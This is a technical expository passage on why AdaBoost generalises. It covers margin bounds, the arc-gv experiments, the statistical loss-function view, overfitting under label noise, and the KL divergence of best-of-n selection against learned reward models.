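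| Splice sites | 6.79% | 7.22% | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

AdaBoost's average margins were two to four times as large as arc-gv's. Because arc-gv could not build deeper trees, it had apparently raised the smallest margins by lowering the margins on most other examples. Reyzin and Schapire concluded that the theory no longer predicted better generalisation for arc-gv, because the 1998 bound depends on the whole distribution of margins.

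The test errors of AdaBoost and arc-gv barely differ. On the two digit datasets, AdaBoost misclassified one and five fewer images out of 5,000. On the breast cancer dataset, arc-gv did slightly better, although AdaBoost's average margin was almost four times as large. Reyzin and Schapire mention in a footnote that with more rounds the two algorithms' margins begin to converge, and so do their test errors.

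The stump runs also differ from the original puzzle, which concerns boosting that continues after training error reaches zero. On three of the five datasets, the smallest margin was negative on average for both algorithms. A negative smallest margin means that the vote still mislabels at least one training example, so many of these runs had not reached zero training error.

### Whether depth was part of the theory

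The 1998 theorem already included complexity, as |*H*| or the VC dimension *d*, and Breiman had tried to hold it constant, so the defence was not entirely an afterthought. But *H* is the whole family of trees that an algorithm may choose from, and both algorithms chose from the family of 16-leaf trees. Under the theorem as stated, they therefore have the same complexity, however deep their trees are. Reyzin and Schapire needed a finer measure, and they settled on depth after Breiman's result was known, though they cite work from 2002 that had already used depth in this way.

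A rough count suggests that tree depth has little effect on the bound. A 16-leaf tree has 15 splits. In the digit images, each split can test any of 196 pixels at one of three cut-offs, so the splits add 15 × ln 588, or about 96, to ln |*H*|. The leaf labels add about 11, and the tree's shape adds at most ln 9,700,000, or about 16. Allowing every shape instead of just one would therefore raise ln |*H*| only from about 107 to 123. The 1998 bound grows with the square root of ln |*H*|, so it would rise by about 7%. Arc-gv's smallest margins on the digits were 8% larger than AdaBoost's, which would lower the bound by about the same amount. The actual differences in depth were much smaller than in this extreme case, so the bound would still be slightly lower for arc-gv.

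Deeper trees may well overfit more than this count implies, but if so, the 1998 bound does not explain it. The depth argument shows that Breiman's comparison was not fully controlled, but not that margins and complexity together account for the size or even the direction of the differences.

The stump experiment was a fairer test because Reyzin and Schapire said what result would count against them. If arc-gv had obtained higher margins without deeper trees and still done worse, that "would put the margins theory into serious doubt". That did not happen, because arc-gv's margins with stumps were lower overall. Reyzin and Schapire also tried other base classifiers of constant complexity, and AdaBoost had the higher average margin every time. They left open whether any base classifier would allow the test, and predicted that arc-gv would outperform AdaBoost if one did.

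### Margins between the smallest and the largest

In *On the Margin Explanation of Boosting Algorithms* (2008), Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues argued that Reyzin and Schapire had not fully answered Breiman. Breiman's bound, which depended on the smallest margin, was still sharper than the 1998 bound. Reyzin and Schapire had also compared average margins, which do not appear in the 1998 bound. A full answer required a bound that used the whole distribution of margins and was sharper than Breiman's.

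Suppose that no training example has a margin below 0.1, that 1% have margins below 0.3 and that 10% have margins below 0.5. A bound can then use θ = 0.1 at no cost, θ = 0.3 by writing off 1% of the examples, or θ = 0.5 by writing off 10%. Wang and colleagues' bound uses whichever choice gives the lowest result. They call the chosen θ the equilibrium margin. If *q* is the share of examples written off and θ(*q*) the margin this makes available, then with probability at least 1 − δ

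test error ≤ ln |*H*|/*m* + the minimum over *q* of *D*⁻¹(*q*, *u*),

where *u* = (1/*m*) · ( (8/θ(*q*)²) · ln(2*m*²/ln |*H*|) · ln |*H*| + ln |*H*| + ln(*m*/δ) ).

*D*⁻¹(*q*, *u*) is the largest error rate *p* still statistically compatible with an observed rate *q*. More exactly, it is the *p* ≥ *q* at which the relative entropy *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) equals *u*. Breiman's case is *q* = 0, where the bound cannot disregard any training examples. Wang and colleagues proved that their bound is always sharper than Breiman's.

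The following figures are for two labels, a million possible base classifiers, δ = 0.01 and margins above 0.5 on every training example.

| Training examples | 1998 bound | Breiman's bound | Equilibrium-margin bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 28% | 157% | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.13% |

Breiman's bound is "sharper" in that it falls faster as the training set grows. With these settings, it drops below the 1998 bound only at around a million examples. At 16,000 examples, the number used in the letter experiment, it is too loose to be informative, and the 1998 bound is the lowest of the three.

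Wang and colleagues tested their theory with stumps on ten datasets, running AdaBoost and arc-gv for 500 rounds each. On eight datasets, AdaBoost had an equilibrium margin at least as large as arc-gv's and fewer training examples below that margin, so under the theory it should have had the lower test error. It did on six of the eight, tied on one and had the higher error on one. AdaBoost also had the lower test error on the other two datasets, where the theory made no prediction. No difference was larger than one percentage point.

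These results go in the direction the theory predicts, but the bound was useless on all ten datasets. The bound is always at least as large as the share of examples written off, which was never below 52%. On the breast cancer data, the bound on AdaBoost's error was above 80%, while the measured error was 5.2%.

Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, connected the earlier bounds through the *k*th margin, which is the *k*th smallest margin in the training set. Let *s* be the share of training examples with margins below θ, and write *L* for ln *m* · ln |*H*| / (θ²*m*). Without constants, the 1998 bound is *s* + √*L*, and theirs is

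*s* + √(*sL*) + *L*.

If *L* is 0.01 and *s* is zero, the 1998 bound gives 10% and Gao and Zhou's gives 1%, the same as Breiman's. If *s* is 4%, the 1998 bound gives 14% and Gao and Zhou's gives 7%. Their bound is also less sensitive to outliers. If one training example in 16,000 has a margin of 0.05 and all the others are above 0.5, Breiman's bound has to use θ = 0.05, which makes *L* a hundred times larger than it would be at θ = 0.5. Gao and Zhou's bound can use θ = 0.5 and let that one example fall below it, which adds almost nothing to the bound.

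This removed the mathematical part of Breiman's objection, since the sharpest bound no longer depended on the smallest margin alone. It did not explain the tree experiments, in which arc-gv had higher margins throughout.

### Raising every margin at once

Martinez and Gray found a way to carry out the test that Reyzin and Schapire had wanted, without arc-gv. They took the trees that AdaBoost had already built and changed only the voting weights. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, looked for the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that make ξ as large as possible while satisfying

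new margin ≥ old margin + ξ, with ξ ≥ 0, for every training example.

This rule cannot decrease any margin, so the choice between the smallest, average and equilibrium margin does not matter. Complexity also stays fixed, because the trees are the same.

With 500 trees of 16 leaves on a set of Australian credit applications, the reweighted vote raised every margin by at least 0.03 over AdaBoost's, but the test error also rose, from 11.06% to 14.42%. With 750 four-leaf trees on the ionosphere data, it again raised every margin by at least 0.03, and the test error fell from 6.60% to 5.66%. The percentages imply that the reweighted vote made 30 mistakes on the credit data, compared with AdaBoost's 23, and six on the ionosphere data, compared with AdaBoost's seven.

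Martinez and Gray then compared the two sets of weights on 20 datasets. With stumps, the program could seldom improve the margins at all. With four-leaf trees it often could, but this rarely changed the test error. With 250, 500 and 750 trees, the new weights did better on two datasets each time, while AdaBoost's own weights did better on two, three and four datasets respectively. With 1,000 trees, the new weights did better on six datasets and worse on one. Over all four sizes, the new weights did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 10, and the other 58 were ties.

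Larger margins at equal complexity therefore do not reliably lower the test error. Reyzin and Schapire had summarised the theory as the claim that larger margins lower the error when all other factors are equal, and that claim fails as a general rule. The counts do not show that larger margins are harmful either, and Martinez and Gray do not claim to have refuted the theory.

Other experiments are more favourable to the margin explanation. *Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting* describes a method for shrinking a large vote to fewer base classifiers while preserving its margins. When the researchers applied it to LightGBM, a widely used boosting program, the smaller vote had better margins and a lower test error than a vote of the same size that LightGBM trained directly. Martinez and Gray also cite two algorithms that optimise the distribution of margins instead of the minimum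 margin, and that beat AdaBoost on many datasets.

### The smallest margin as a proxy

Breiman wanted low error on new data, which no algorithm can observe during training. Arc-gv instead optimised an imperfect proxy, the smallest margin, which a theorem had linked to that error. With trees, arc-gv increased the smallest margin on all five datasets but had higher error on new data. Overoptimising a reward model is similar, in that the score rises while the true reward falls. None of these papers draws that comparison.

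With trees limited to 16 leaves, arc-gv raised its proxy, the minimum margin, by choosing deeper trees, which the limit allowed. With stumps, which all have the same depth, it raised the minimum by lowering the margins on most examples. Its objective included neither tree depth nor the margins on those other examples. Reyzin and Schapire suggested that arc-gv may be unable to achieve higher margins overall unless it "cheats" on complexity.

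The analogy with overoptimisation is limited, because overoptimisation occurs as selection by one scorer becomes stronger. Reyzin and Schapire's tables compare two algorithms after the same number of rounds, so they do not show that arc-gv gets worse the longer it runs. AdaBoost also raises margins, and on the letters dataset its test error fell as margins rose over the first 1,000 rounds.

### Tight bounds and what they settle

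For two decades researchers had proved only upper limits on the error. Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019), in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*, proved the first lower limits in terms of margins. They constructed data on which every algorithm must do badly. One item has nearly all the probability, and each of many rare items appears with probability 1/(10*m*), so a training set of *m* examples misses any given rare item about 90% of the time. The rare items have random labels, so an algorithm can only guess the ones it has not seen.

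A vote can have margins of θ on at most roughly ln |*H*|/θ² rare items. This makes the unavoidable error about ln |*H*|/(θ²*m*), close to Gao and Zhou's upper bound. No bound that uses only these quantities can be much better, because the error is that high on some data. Grønlund and colleagues added that such a result might encourage researchers to look for explanations other than margins.

*Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) closed the remaining gap for finite families of base classifiers. With 16,000 training examples, 10% of them below the chosen margin, the gap was a factor of about 1.7, ignoring constants. The new proof uses the main idea of the 1998 proof, which is to replace the full vote with a small random one. This replacement causes discrepancies on the training data and on new data, which partly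 cancel. Larsen and Schalburg kept the cancelling terms that the 1998 proof had discarded.

For infinite families, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, proved a bound close to the lower limit. They also pointed out that if every base classifier has a weighted error of at most ½ − γ, the best worst-case error a boosting method can achieve is of order *d*/(γ²*m*), and AdaBoost's can be larger by a factor of ln(γ²*m*/*d*). They proved that a majority vote of three AdaBoost classifiers, each trained on its own sample, achieves the best rate on average.

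In July 2026, Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, settled AdaBoost's own rate. The idea for the proof came out of exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5. After at least ln(*m*)/γ² rounds, AdaBoost's test error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

*d* ln(*m*γ²/*d*)/(*m*γ²) + ln(1/δ)/*m*.

A lower bound from 2023 matches this up to constant factors over a wide range of *m*, *d* and γ. With 16,000 examples and weighted errors of at most 40%, the bound requires 968 rounds. Further rounds do not change it, whereas the 1997 guarantee became weaker with every round. Running AdaBoost for longer therefore does not worsen its worst-case rate if the assumption about weighted errors holds. With noisy labels the assumption can fail, because the weighted errors drift towards ½.

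This result came 28 years after the first margin theorem, and it answers a narrower question than the one Breiman raised. A tight bound gives the error on the hardest data its assumptions allow, up to an unknown constant. Two algorithms can have the same worst-case rate and still differ by a factor of two on a particular dataset. The bounds can even favour the less accurate algorithm. They all improve as margins grow, so if we treat the 16-leaf trees as a single family, arc-gv's larger margins give it the better guarantee on the 1s and 7s, where it made 88 mistakes to AdaBoost's 48.

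## The statistical view of boosting and the advice it gave

While learning theorists argued about margins, most statisticians adopted another account of AdaBoost. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, showed that AdaBoost minimises, one step at a time, a loss function closely related to logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities. Their work led to gradient boosting and to advice on how to keep boosting from overfitting. Mease and Wyner (2008), in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, tested the advice on simulated data and found that much of it made AdaBoost less accurate.

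### How the voting weights follow from a loss function

With labels of +1 and −1, let *F*(*x*) be the sum of AdaBoost's weighted votes on an example *x* whose correct label is *y*. Then *yF*(*x*) is the margin before the voting weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The exponential loss on the example is e^(−*yF*(*x*)), which is 1 for a tied vote, about 0.05 when *yF*(*x*) is 3 and about 20 when *yF*(*x*) is −3.

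Suppose AdaBoost has already built *F* and now adds a base classifier *g* with voting weight α, leaving the earlier votes alone. The loss on each example becomes

e^(−*yF*(*x*)) · e^(−α*yg*(*x*)).

The new round cannot change the first factor. Rescaled to sum to 1 over the training set, these first factors are exactly AdaBoost's example weights. The second factor is e^(−α) where *g* is right and e^α where *g* is wrong. If *g* has a weighted error of ε, the round therefore multiplies the total loss by

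(1 − ε)e^(−α) + εe^α.

This is smallest when εe^α = (1 − ε)e^(−α), which gives

α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).

That is AdaBoost's voting weight. With this weight, each round multiplies the loss by 2√(ε(1 − ε)), the same factor that appears in Freund and Schapire's bound on the training error. In the email example, the average loss falls from 1 to 0.80, 0.62 and 0.40 over the three rounds. The training error is then zero but the loss is not, so further rounds can still reduce it.

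AdaBoost is connected to logistic regression through the *F* that minimizes its expected loss. If a fraction *p* of the items at *x* have the label +1, the expected loss there is *p*e^(−*F*) + (1 − *p*)e^*F*, which is smallest at *F* = ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), half the log-odds. Logistic regression models the log-odds as a sum of terms, and AdaBoost's *F* is also a sum. Solving for *p* gives a probability estimate, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−2*F*)). The estimated probability of the correct label is 99% for the two emails that every rule labels correctly and 69% for the three that only the exclamation-mark rule mislabels.

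Friedman and colleagues thought that AdaBoost beats a single base classifier largely because it fits a sum of many simple functions. They wrote only that AdaBoost seems resistant to overfitting "for some reason", and did not claim to explain its behaviour after the training error reaches zero. Breiman pointed out this gap in a comment on their paper, as did Freund and Schapire.

### What the view made possible and what it recommended

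Once AdaBoost had a loss function, statisticians could try a different one. Friedman and colleagues introduced LogitBoost, which uses the loss from logistic regression, ln(1 + e^(−2*yF*(*x*))). An example with *yF*(*x*) = −5 has a loss of 148 under AdaBoost's exponential loss but 10 under the logistic loss. Badly misclassified examples, which may have wrong labels, therefore have less influence on LogitBoost.

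Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, extended the idea to a general method, gradient boosting. Each round fits a new tree to the changes in the current predictions that would reduce the loss. With squared error, the tree's target is the actual value minus the current prediction. If the model predicts €200,000 for a house that sold for €230,000, the next tree's target for that house is €30,000. Other losses give other targets, so the same procedure can predict quantities as well as labels. Bühlmann and Hothorn (2007), in *Boosting Algorithms*, credit the 2000 paper with making these uses possible. LightGBM is a modern implementation of gradient boosting.

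Mease and Wyner collected the practical advice that statisticians had drawn from this view. Some of it came from a 2001 textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, and some from later work by other people.

| Advice | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Use stumps if the best decision rule depends on a sum of separate effects | Larger trees fit interactions between features that do not exist |
| Use smaller trees when the labels are noisier | Larger trees fit the noise more easily |
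| Use LogitBoost for noisy data | Its loss gives less influence to mislabelled examples |
| Stop early | Once the vote is complex enough for the real pattern, further rounds fit noise |
| Apply shrinkage, which multiplies every voting weight by a small number such as 0.1 | Small steps overfit less and lead to a more accurate vote |
| Require several training examples in every leaf | Very small leaves give the trees too much freedom |

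### Testing the advice with 200 training points

Mease and Wyner used artificial data so they would know the lowest possible error rate. Each item had 20 features, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and only the first five mattered. If those five summed to more than 2.5, the label was +1 with probability 90%; otherwise, the probability was 10%. Even the best rule therefore mislabels 10% of items. That rule compares a sum of separate effects with a cut-off, and the advice recommended stumps for this kind of problem.

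They trained on 200 items, tested on 1,000 and ran each method for 1,000 rounds, repeating everything 100 times. In a second simulation they used 400 training items, and the more likely label alternated across ten equal bands of a single feature. The main trees had eight leaves. The table gives the differences in test error in percentage points, after 1,000 rounds unless otherwise noted.

| Comparison | First simulation | Second simulation |
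|---|---|---|
| Eight-leaf trees or stumps, 10% noise | Trees better in 96 of 100 runs, by 3.1 points on average | Trees better in 93, by 2.9 |
| Eight-leaf trees or stumps, no noise | Stumps better in 81, by 0.9 | Equal in all 100 |
| AdaBoost or LogitBoost, 10% noise | AdaBoost better in 96, by 3.1 | AdaBoost better in 100, by 6.9 |
| No shrinkage or shrinkage of 0.1, 10% noise | No shrinkage better in 95, by 2.1 | Shrinkage better at 1,000 rounds; no shrinkage better in 87 at 5,000 rounds, by 1.2 |
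| Leaves of any size or at least 15 examples per leaf, 10% noise | Any size better in 67, by 0.5 | Any size better in 65, by 0.5 |

The results with and without noise contradict the advice about tree size most directly. In the first simulation, stumps did better than larger trees only when there was little or no noise, although noise was supposed to favour stumps. Larger trees coped better with wrong labels in these simulations, but they are not better in general. Even with eight-leaf trees, AdaBoost had an average error of 24.6% in the first simulation, far above the best possible 10%.

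The first simulation also showed that held-out exponential loss can be a poor guide to accuracy. In the run that Mease and Wyner plotted, the loss on new data grew exponentially throughout the 1,000 rounds, while classification error continued to fall on average. A rule of stopping when the held-out loss began to rise would have ended training after one round. The boosting program gbm used this loss to estimate when to stop.

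The loss grows because *F* keeps getting larger in absolute value. After 10 rounds, almost all the probability estimates were above 99% or below 1%, although every true probability was 90% or 10%. A new item with *yF*(*x*) = −20 adds about 485 million to the loss but counts as only one classification mistake. The measured loss on new data got worse while the result users wanted got better, which is the reverse of overoptimisation.

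In the most surprising experiment, every item had a 20% chance of the label +1, whatever its features, so the best rule always answers −1 and has an error of 20%. Mease and Wyner trained AdaBoost on 5,000 items with trees of up to 256 leaves. Its test error rose at first but then fell, reaching an average of 20.0% after 1,000 rounds. In 99 of the 100 repetitions, its final error was below the first tree's. AdaBoost had also fitted every training label, including the roughly 1,000 that disagreed with the best rule.

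In another experiment with 5,000 items, five features and 10% noise, AdaBoost reached an error of 10.5%. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training item approaches an error of 18% on such data, although it fits the training data equally well.

### Six replies and a rejoinder

The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published six replies to the paper. Bennett examined the numerical optimisation and found that LogitBoost's apparent overfitting was partly a software problem. After about 375 rounds of the second simulation, LogitBoost's fixed step became too large to lower the training loss, and its test error then got worse. Until then it had competed well with AdaBoost. Bennett concluded that a better step size or a sensible stopping rule would fix the problem. Mease and Wyner did not answer this point in their rejoinder, so the LogitBoost comparison is the weakest of their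 results.

Bennett also found that the effect of 1,000 rounds depends on the size of the trees. In one run of the first simulation, AdaBoost with stumps often repeated classifiers and produced only 158 distinct ones. With larger trees, nearly every round produced a new one. The larger trees reached a small training loss and a large margin much sooner, and the vote changed little after that.

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani denied that their view implied most of the advice, including using small trees for noisy problems and basing a stopping rule on the training loss. They reran the first simulation 20 times and confirmed that, without shrinkage, eight-leaf trees beat stumps. But stumps with shrinkage did best, and the advantage of the larger trees disappeared with 2,000 training items instead of 200. They admitted they were "not sure why" the larger trees had won and suggested that the extra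 splits, being mostly noise, averaged out as in bagging.

Mease and Wyner replied that stumps with shrinkage overfit, so they beat the larger trees only if boosting stops before about 600 rounds. This is a fair objection to the size of the advantage, since a practitioner has to estimate the right stopping point, but held-out data often make that possible. Shrinkage with stumps and early stopping remained good advice for getting the lowest error on this problem, though the statistical view did little to explain why the unrestricted trees did not overfit.

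Bühlmann and Yu objected to the simulation. Its best decision rule depends on a sum, but its log-odds are not a sum, because the probability jumps from 10% to 90% at the boundary. A sum of stumps therefore cannot represent the log-odds, which the statistical view says AdaBoost estimates. Bühlmann and Yu designed data whose log-odds are a sum, and stumps did better in a single run trained on 100 items. When Mease and Wyner averaged 100 runs on the same kind of data, the eight-leaf trees had the lower error after 1,000 rounds and showed no overfitting, while the stumps overfitted.

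Bühlmann and Yu also cited a 2006 prediction contest that a former student of Bühlmann's had won using LogitBoost with stumps, shrinkage and early stopping. This one win shows that the recommended combination could work very well on real data, but not that each ingredient helped.

Freund and Schapire thought that the statistical view treated AdaBoost as solving a harder problem than it needed to. To label an item correctly, a classifier only has to determine whether the probability of +1 is above or below one half. If the true probability is 20%, an estimate can be almost 30 percentage points too high and still give the right label. They added that minimising exponential loss cannot by itself guarantee anything about new data. Once *F* labels every training example correctly, multiplying it by a large enough constant makes the training loss as small as one likes without changing any labels.

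They argued that margins explained the first simulation better, since larger trees are more complex but also produce much larger margins. Bennett's measurements supported this for the noisy data. Without noise, the larger trees again had larger margins, but stumps performed as well or better. Bennett concluded that adding margins to the optimisation account was still not enough.

### Averaging many perfect fits

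In their reply, Buja and Stuetzle revived Breiman's idea that AdaBoost might mainly correct systematic errors early in a run and later behave like a random forest. Random forests, also Breiman's method, average many large trees that differ because of deliberate randomness. AdaBoost has no random steps, but its example weights can keep shifting so erratically that successive trees are nearly as varied as random ones.

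They cited an experiment in which Wyner doubled AdaBoost's voting weights. Replacing α by 2α in the formula for the change in loss gives

(1 − ε) · ε/(1 − ε) + ε · (1 − ε)/ε = 1.

The training loss then never falls. With C4.5 trees, this version still performed about as well as ordinary AdaBoost on average, so it is hard to attribute AdaBoost's accuracy to minimising that loss.

Wyner, Olson and colleagues developed the averaging idea further in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015). An interpolating classifier labels every training example correctly. They argued that interpolation can protect against noise if each wrong label changes the classifier's predictions only in a tiny region around that example. Averaging many such classifiers shrinks these regions further. They call the result "spiked-smooth" because it is smooth almost everywhere,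 with narrow spikes at the wrong labels.

A small example shows why the shape of the regions matters. Suppose 20 training points lie in a square divided into 20 rows and 20 columns, with exactly one point in each row and one in each column. The best rule always answers +1, but five of the points are labelled −1. Trees that split halfway between neighbouring points can divide the square into 400 cells.

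- Large trees can isolate the five points in one cell each. The classifier is then wrong on 5 of 400 cells, or 1.25%.
- Trees that use only the horizontal position must give up the five whole columns, or 25% of the square.
- A sum of stumps scores each row and each column separately. It can fit the five points by lowering the scores of their rows and columns, but it is then wrong wherever a lowered row crosses a lowered column. That makes 25 cells, or 6.25%.

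The example is consistent with the simulations in which larger trees handled noise better than stumps. It also suggests why stumps can outperform larger trees on clean data, where there are no wrong labels to isolate. Wyner and colleagues did not prove that AdaBoost finds the best arrangement of cells, so they relied on experiments to show that it moves toward it.

They repeated the pure-noise experiment with 5,000 items and 20 features and divided the 1,000 rounds into ten blocks of 100. Any sum can be divided this way, but here the trees in each block, voting without the others, already labelled all the training data correctly. AdaBoost's final vote therefore combined ten interpolating classifiers. AdaBoost disagreed with the best rule on 14.3% of new items after nine rounds, 1.75% after 100 and 0.08% after 1,000.

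Averaging helps only if the classifiers make different mistakes. In a simulation with five features, 400 training items and 20% noise, Wyner and colleagues measured the correlation between the mistakes of different blocks. The average was 0.49 for AdaBoost, 0.81 for a random forest and 0.92 for bagging. Over 200 repetitions, AdaBoost disagreed with the best rule on 19% of new items after ten rounds and on 15% after 100. Wyner and colleagues could not say when AdaBoost produces such varied blocks, and present their account as a conjecture.

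Contrary to the earlier advice, it predicts that AdaBoost should do best with large trees, many rounds and no early stopping. Mease and Wyner had already reported such results in 2008, and both also co-wrote the later paper, so real data provide a better test. On 5,404 recordings of vowels, test error fell steadily as the trees got deeper. With trees up to eight splits deep, AdaBoost's error was 9.0% after 1,000 rounds, against 9.4% for a random forest.

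Wyner and colleagues then reversed 100 of the roughly 3,800 training labels. AdaBoost's error rate rose to 10.2% and the random forest's to 10.0%, while the nearest-neighbour classifier's rose from 10.5% to 12.6%. AdaBoost was more robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier, as the account predicts, but less robust than the random forest, whose error rose half as much.

### Where boosting does overfit

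In their rejoinder, Mease and Wyner defined overfitting as a rise in classification error as the rounds continue. Researchers have found several conditions under which AdaBoost overfits by that definition.

Mease and Wyner cite *Boosting in the Limit* (Grove and Schuurmans, 1998) for examples in which the test error eventually rises in very long runs. Reyzin and Schapire describe the increase as slight and say it comes only after an extremely large number of rounds. Because the rise can come so late and every experiment has to stop at some point, the claim that boosting always overfits eventually is hard to refute. Computers also limit how long boosting can run. In one of Bennett's runs with 16-leaf trees, the training loss fell below 10^(−322) after 1,017 rounds, and the program failed with a division by zero.

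Overfitting also occurs much sooner when there are few features. Bickel and Ritov, in a reply subtitled "And Yet It Overfits", placed 500 training items on five concentric circles in two dimensions and boosted eight-leaf trees. The error began to rise after tens of rounds. By round 800, AdaBoost was only slightly better than the nearest-neighbour classifier. Using another 200 items to choose when to stop avoided most of the increase in error.

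When Bickel and Ritov added eight irrelevant features, AdaBoost without early stopping became as accurate as AdaBoost with it. They called this surprising, but Mease and Wyner thought it was to be expected. The result fits the interpolation account, because every added feature gives the trees more ways to isolate a wrong label. With *n* training points, *d* features and a share *q* of wrong labels, the wrong labels can occupy as little as *q*/*n*^(*d* − 1) of a grid like the one above. With one feature this is *q*, the same as for the nearest-neighbour classifier.

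But AdaBoost's error can be far above that minimum. In a two-dimensional test with 400 points and 20% wrong labels, Wyner and colleagues found that it mislabelled 13% of the square after 100 rounds, when the minimum would have been 0.05%. Repeated feature values also raise the error. When Bickel and Ritov restricted the two relevant features to 24 distinct combinations, boosting without early stopping had an error about midway between those of boosting with early stopping and the nearest-neighbour classifier. Mease and Wyner agreed that AdaBoost behaves very differently on such data and said that they had studied only continuous features for that reason.

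Stumps overfit noisy data even when there are more features. In the five-feature simulation of Wyner and colleagues, the stumps got worse after about 25 rounds. After 250 rounds, their predictions differed from the best rule's on 14.1% of new items, compared with 11.6% for trees of up to 256 leaves. The stumps overfitted more than the trees even though they fitted the training data less closely and got some of the training labels wrong.

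Wrong labels can also make AdaBoost less accurate than other methods without causing its error to rise from round to round. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) cites several reports of poor results on noisy data, including a 2000 study by Thomas Dietterich. The usual explanation is AdaBoost's exponential weighting. A wrongly labelled example with *yF*(*x*) = −3 gets about 400 times the weight of an example with *yF*(*x*) = 3, so much of the weight goes to fitting errors in the labels. LogitBoost and other variants were attempts to correct this.

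Long and Servedio proved that changing the loss is not enough to protect boosting from label noise. Their theorem covers AdaBoost, LogitBoost and every other method of this type whose loss is a smooth convex function of *yF*(*x*) that never increases, has a negative slope at zero and approaches zero for large values. For any such loss and any rate of random label errors between zero and one half, they constructed a dataset that the method learns perfectly without noise, but on which it mislabels half of the examples when trained with noise. Stopping early does not help, and limiting the total voting weight still leaves the error arbitrarily close to one half.

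The construction needs only two base classifiers and four examples, each with the true label +1. The base classifiers give scores between −1 and 1 instead of plain votes. For a small number γ, their scores are as follows.

| Example | First base classifier | Second base classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One easy example | 1 | 0 |
| Two identical examples | γ | −γ |
| One further example | γ | 5γ |

The first base classifier alone labels all four correctly. Now suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, γ is 0.01 and the method minimises exponential loss. A large voting weight for the first base classifier would produce a very large loss whenever the easy example has the wrong label, so its best weight is only about 1.1. That leaves the other three examples with scores close to zero. The method can reduce their total loss by giving the second base classifier a weight of about 10.4, because this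 raises the last example's score by five times as much as it lowers the score of each identical one. The two identical examples then have negative scores, and the vote mislabels both.

This failure comes from forcing one pair of voting weights to serve all four examples. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute Long and Servedio's result to this restriction to linear separators, not to the loss or the algorithm. If a tree could give each distinct example its own score, the exponential loss would be smallest when each score was ½ ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.1, and all of them would be classified correctly. However, Dietterich's experiments used decision trees, so the restriction cannot be the only reason AdaBoost does poorly on noisy data. When the training set is finite, as real ones are, a tree that can isolate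 an example can also fit its wrong label.

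## Best-of-n against a learned reward model

AdaBoost's test error usually fell with more rounds, although researchers had expected it to rise. With best-of-n, performance did eventually get worse, as people had feared. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used reward models to choose among as many as 60,000 answers and found that the true reward rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. They also found a formula for the curve, but the fall has been harder to explain.

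### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, the score. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe the standard way to train one. The reference model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. Training fits the score *r* to these choices, using the preference formula σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) given earlier, by reducing the average, over all comparisons, of

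−ln σ(*r*(chosen answer) − *r*(rejected answer)).

A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. This is LogitBoost's loss with the difference between the two scores in place of 2*yF*(*x*).

Most comparisons involve ordinary answers because the reference model usually writes those, but best-of-n returns unusual ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Whether or Where?* that with n = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model can make serious mistakes in that top 1% with little effect on its average loss.

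### Measuring the strength of selection

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far selection moves a model's output. For each answer that best-of-n returns, we divide its probability under best-of-n by its probability under the reference model and take the natural logarithm. The average of these logarithms is the KL divergence, measured in nats. It is zero for n = 1.

We can calculate it from ranks. Let *u* be the share of the reference model's answers that score lower than a given answer. If there are no ties, the rank *u* of a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* samples has a rank below *u* only if all *n* samples do, which has probability *u*^*n*. The density of its rank is therefore *nu*^(*n* − 1), while the density for a single sample is 1. This gives

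KL = average of ln(*nu*^(*n* − 1)) = ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of ln *u*),

where the averages are over the answers that best-of-n returns. For these answers, the probability that −ln *u* exceeds *t* is e^(−*nt*), so −ln *u* has a mean of 1/*n*, and

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The KL divergence between best-of-n's output distribution and the original model's is 3.6 nats for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, whether the scorer is good or bad. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats on tasks such as summarisation before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-n needs tens of thousands of samples per question to reach the same divergence.

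Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. The derivation treats the ranks as continuous, but a language model has a finite number of possible answers, and each one takes up an interval of ranks. Selection makes the higher ranks within an interval more likely than the lower ones, but they all correspond to the same answer. Merging ranks into answers can therefore reduce the KL divergence but not increase it.

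The formula can greatly overstate the KL divergence. Suppose a model gives the right and the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question equally often, and the scorer prefers the right one. Best-of-n returns the wrong answer with probability 1/2^*n*, so the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For n = 100, the formula gives 3.6 nats.

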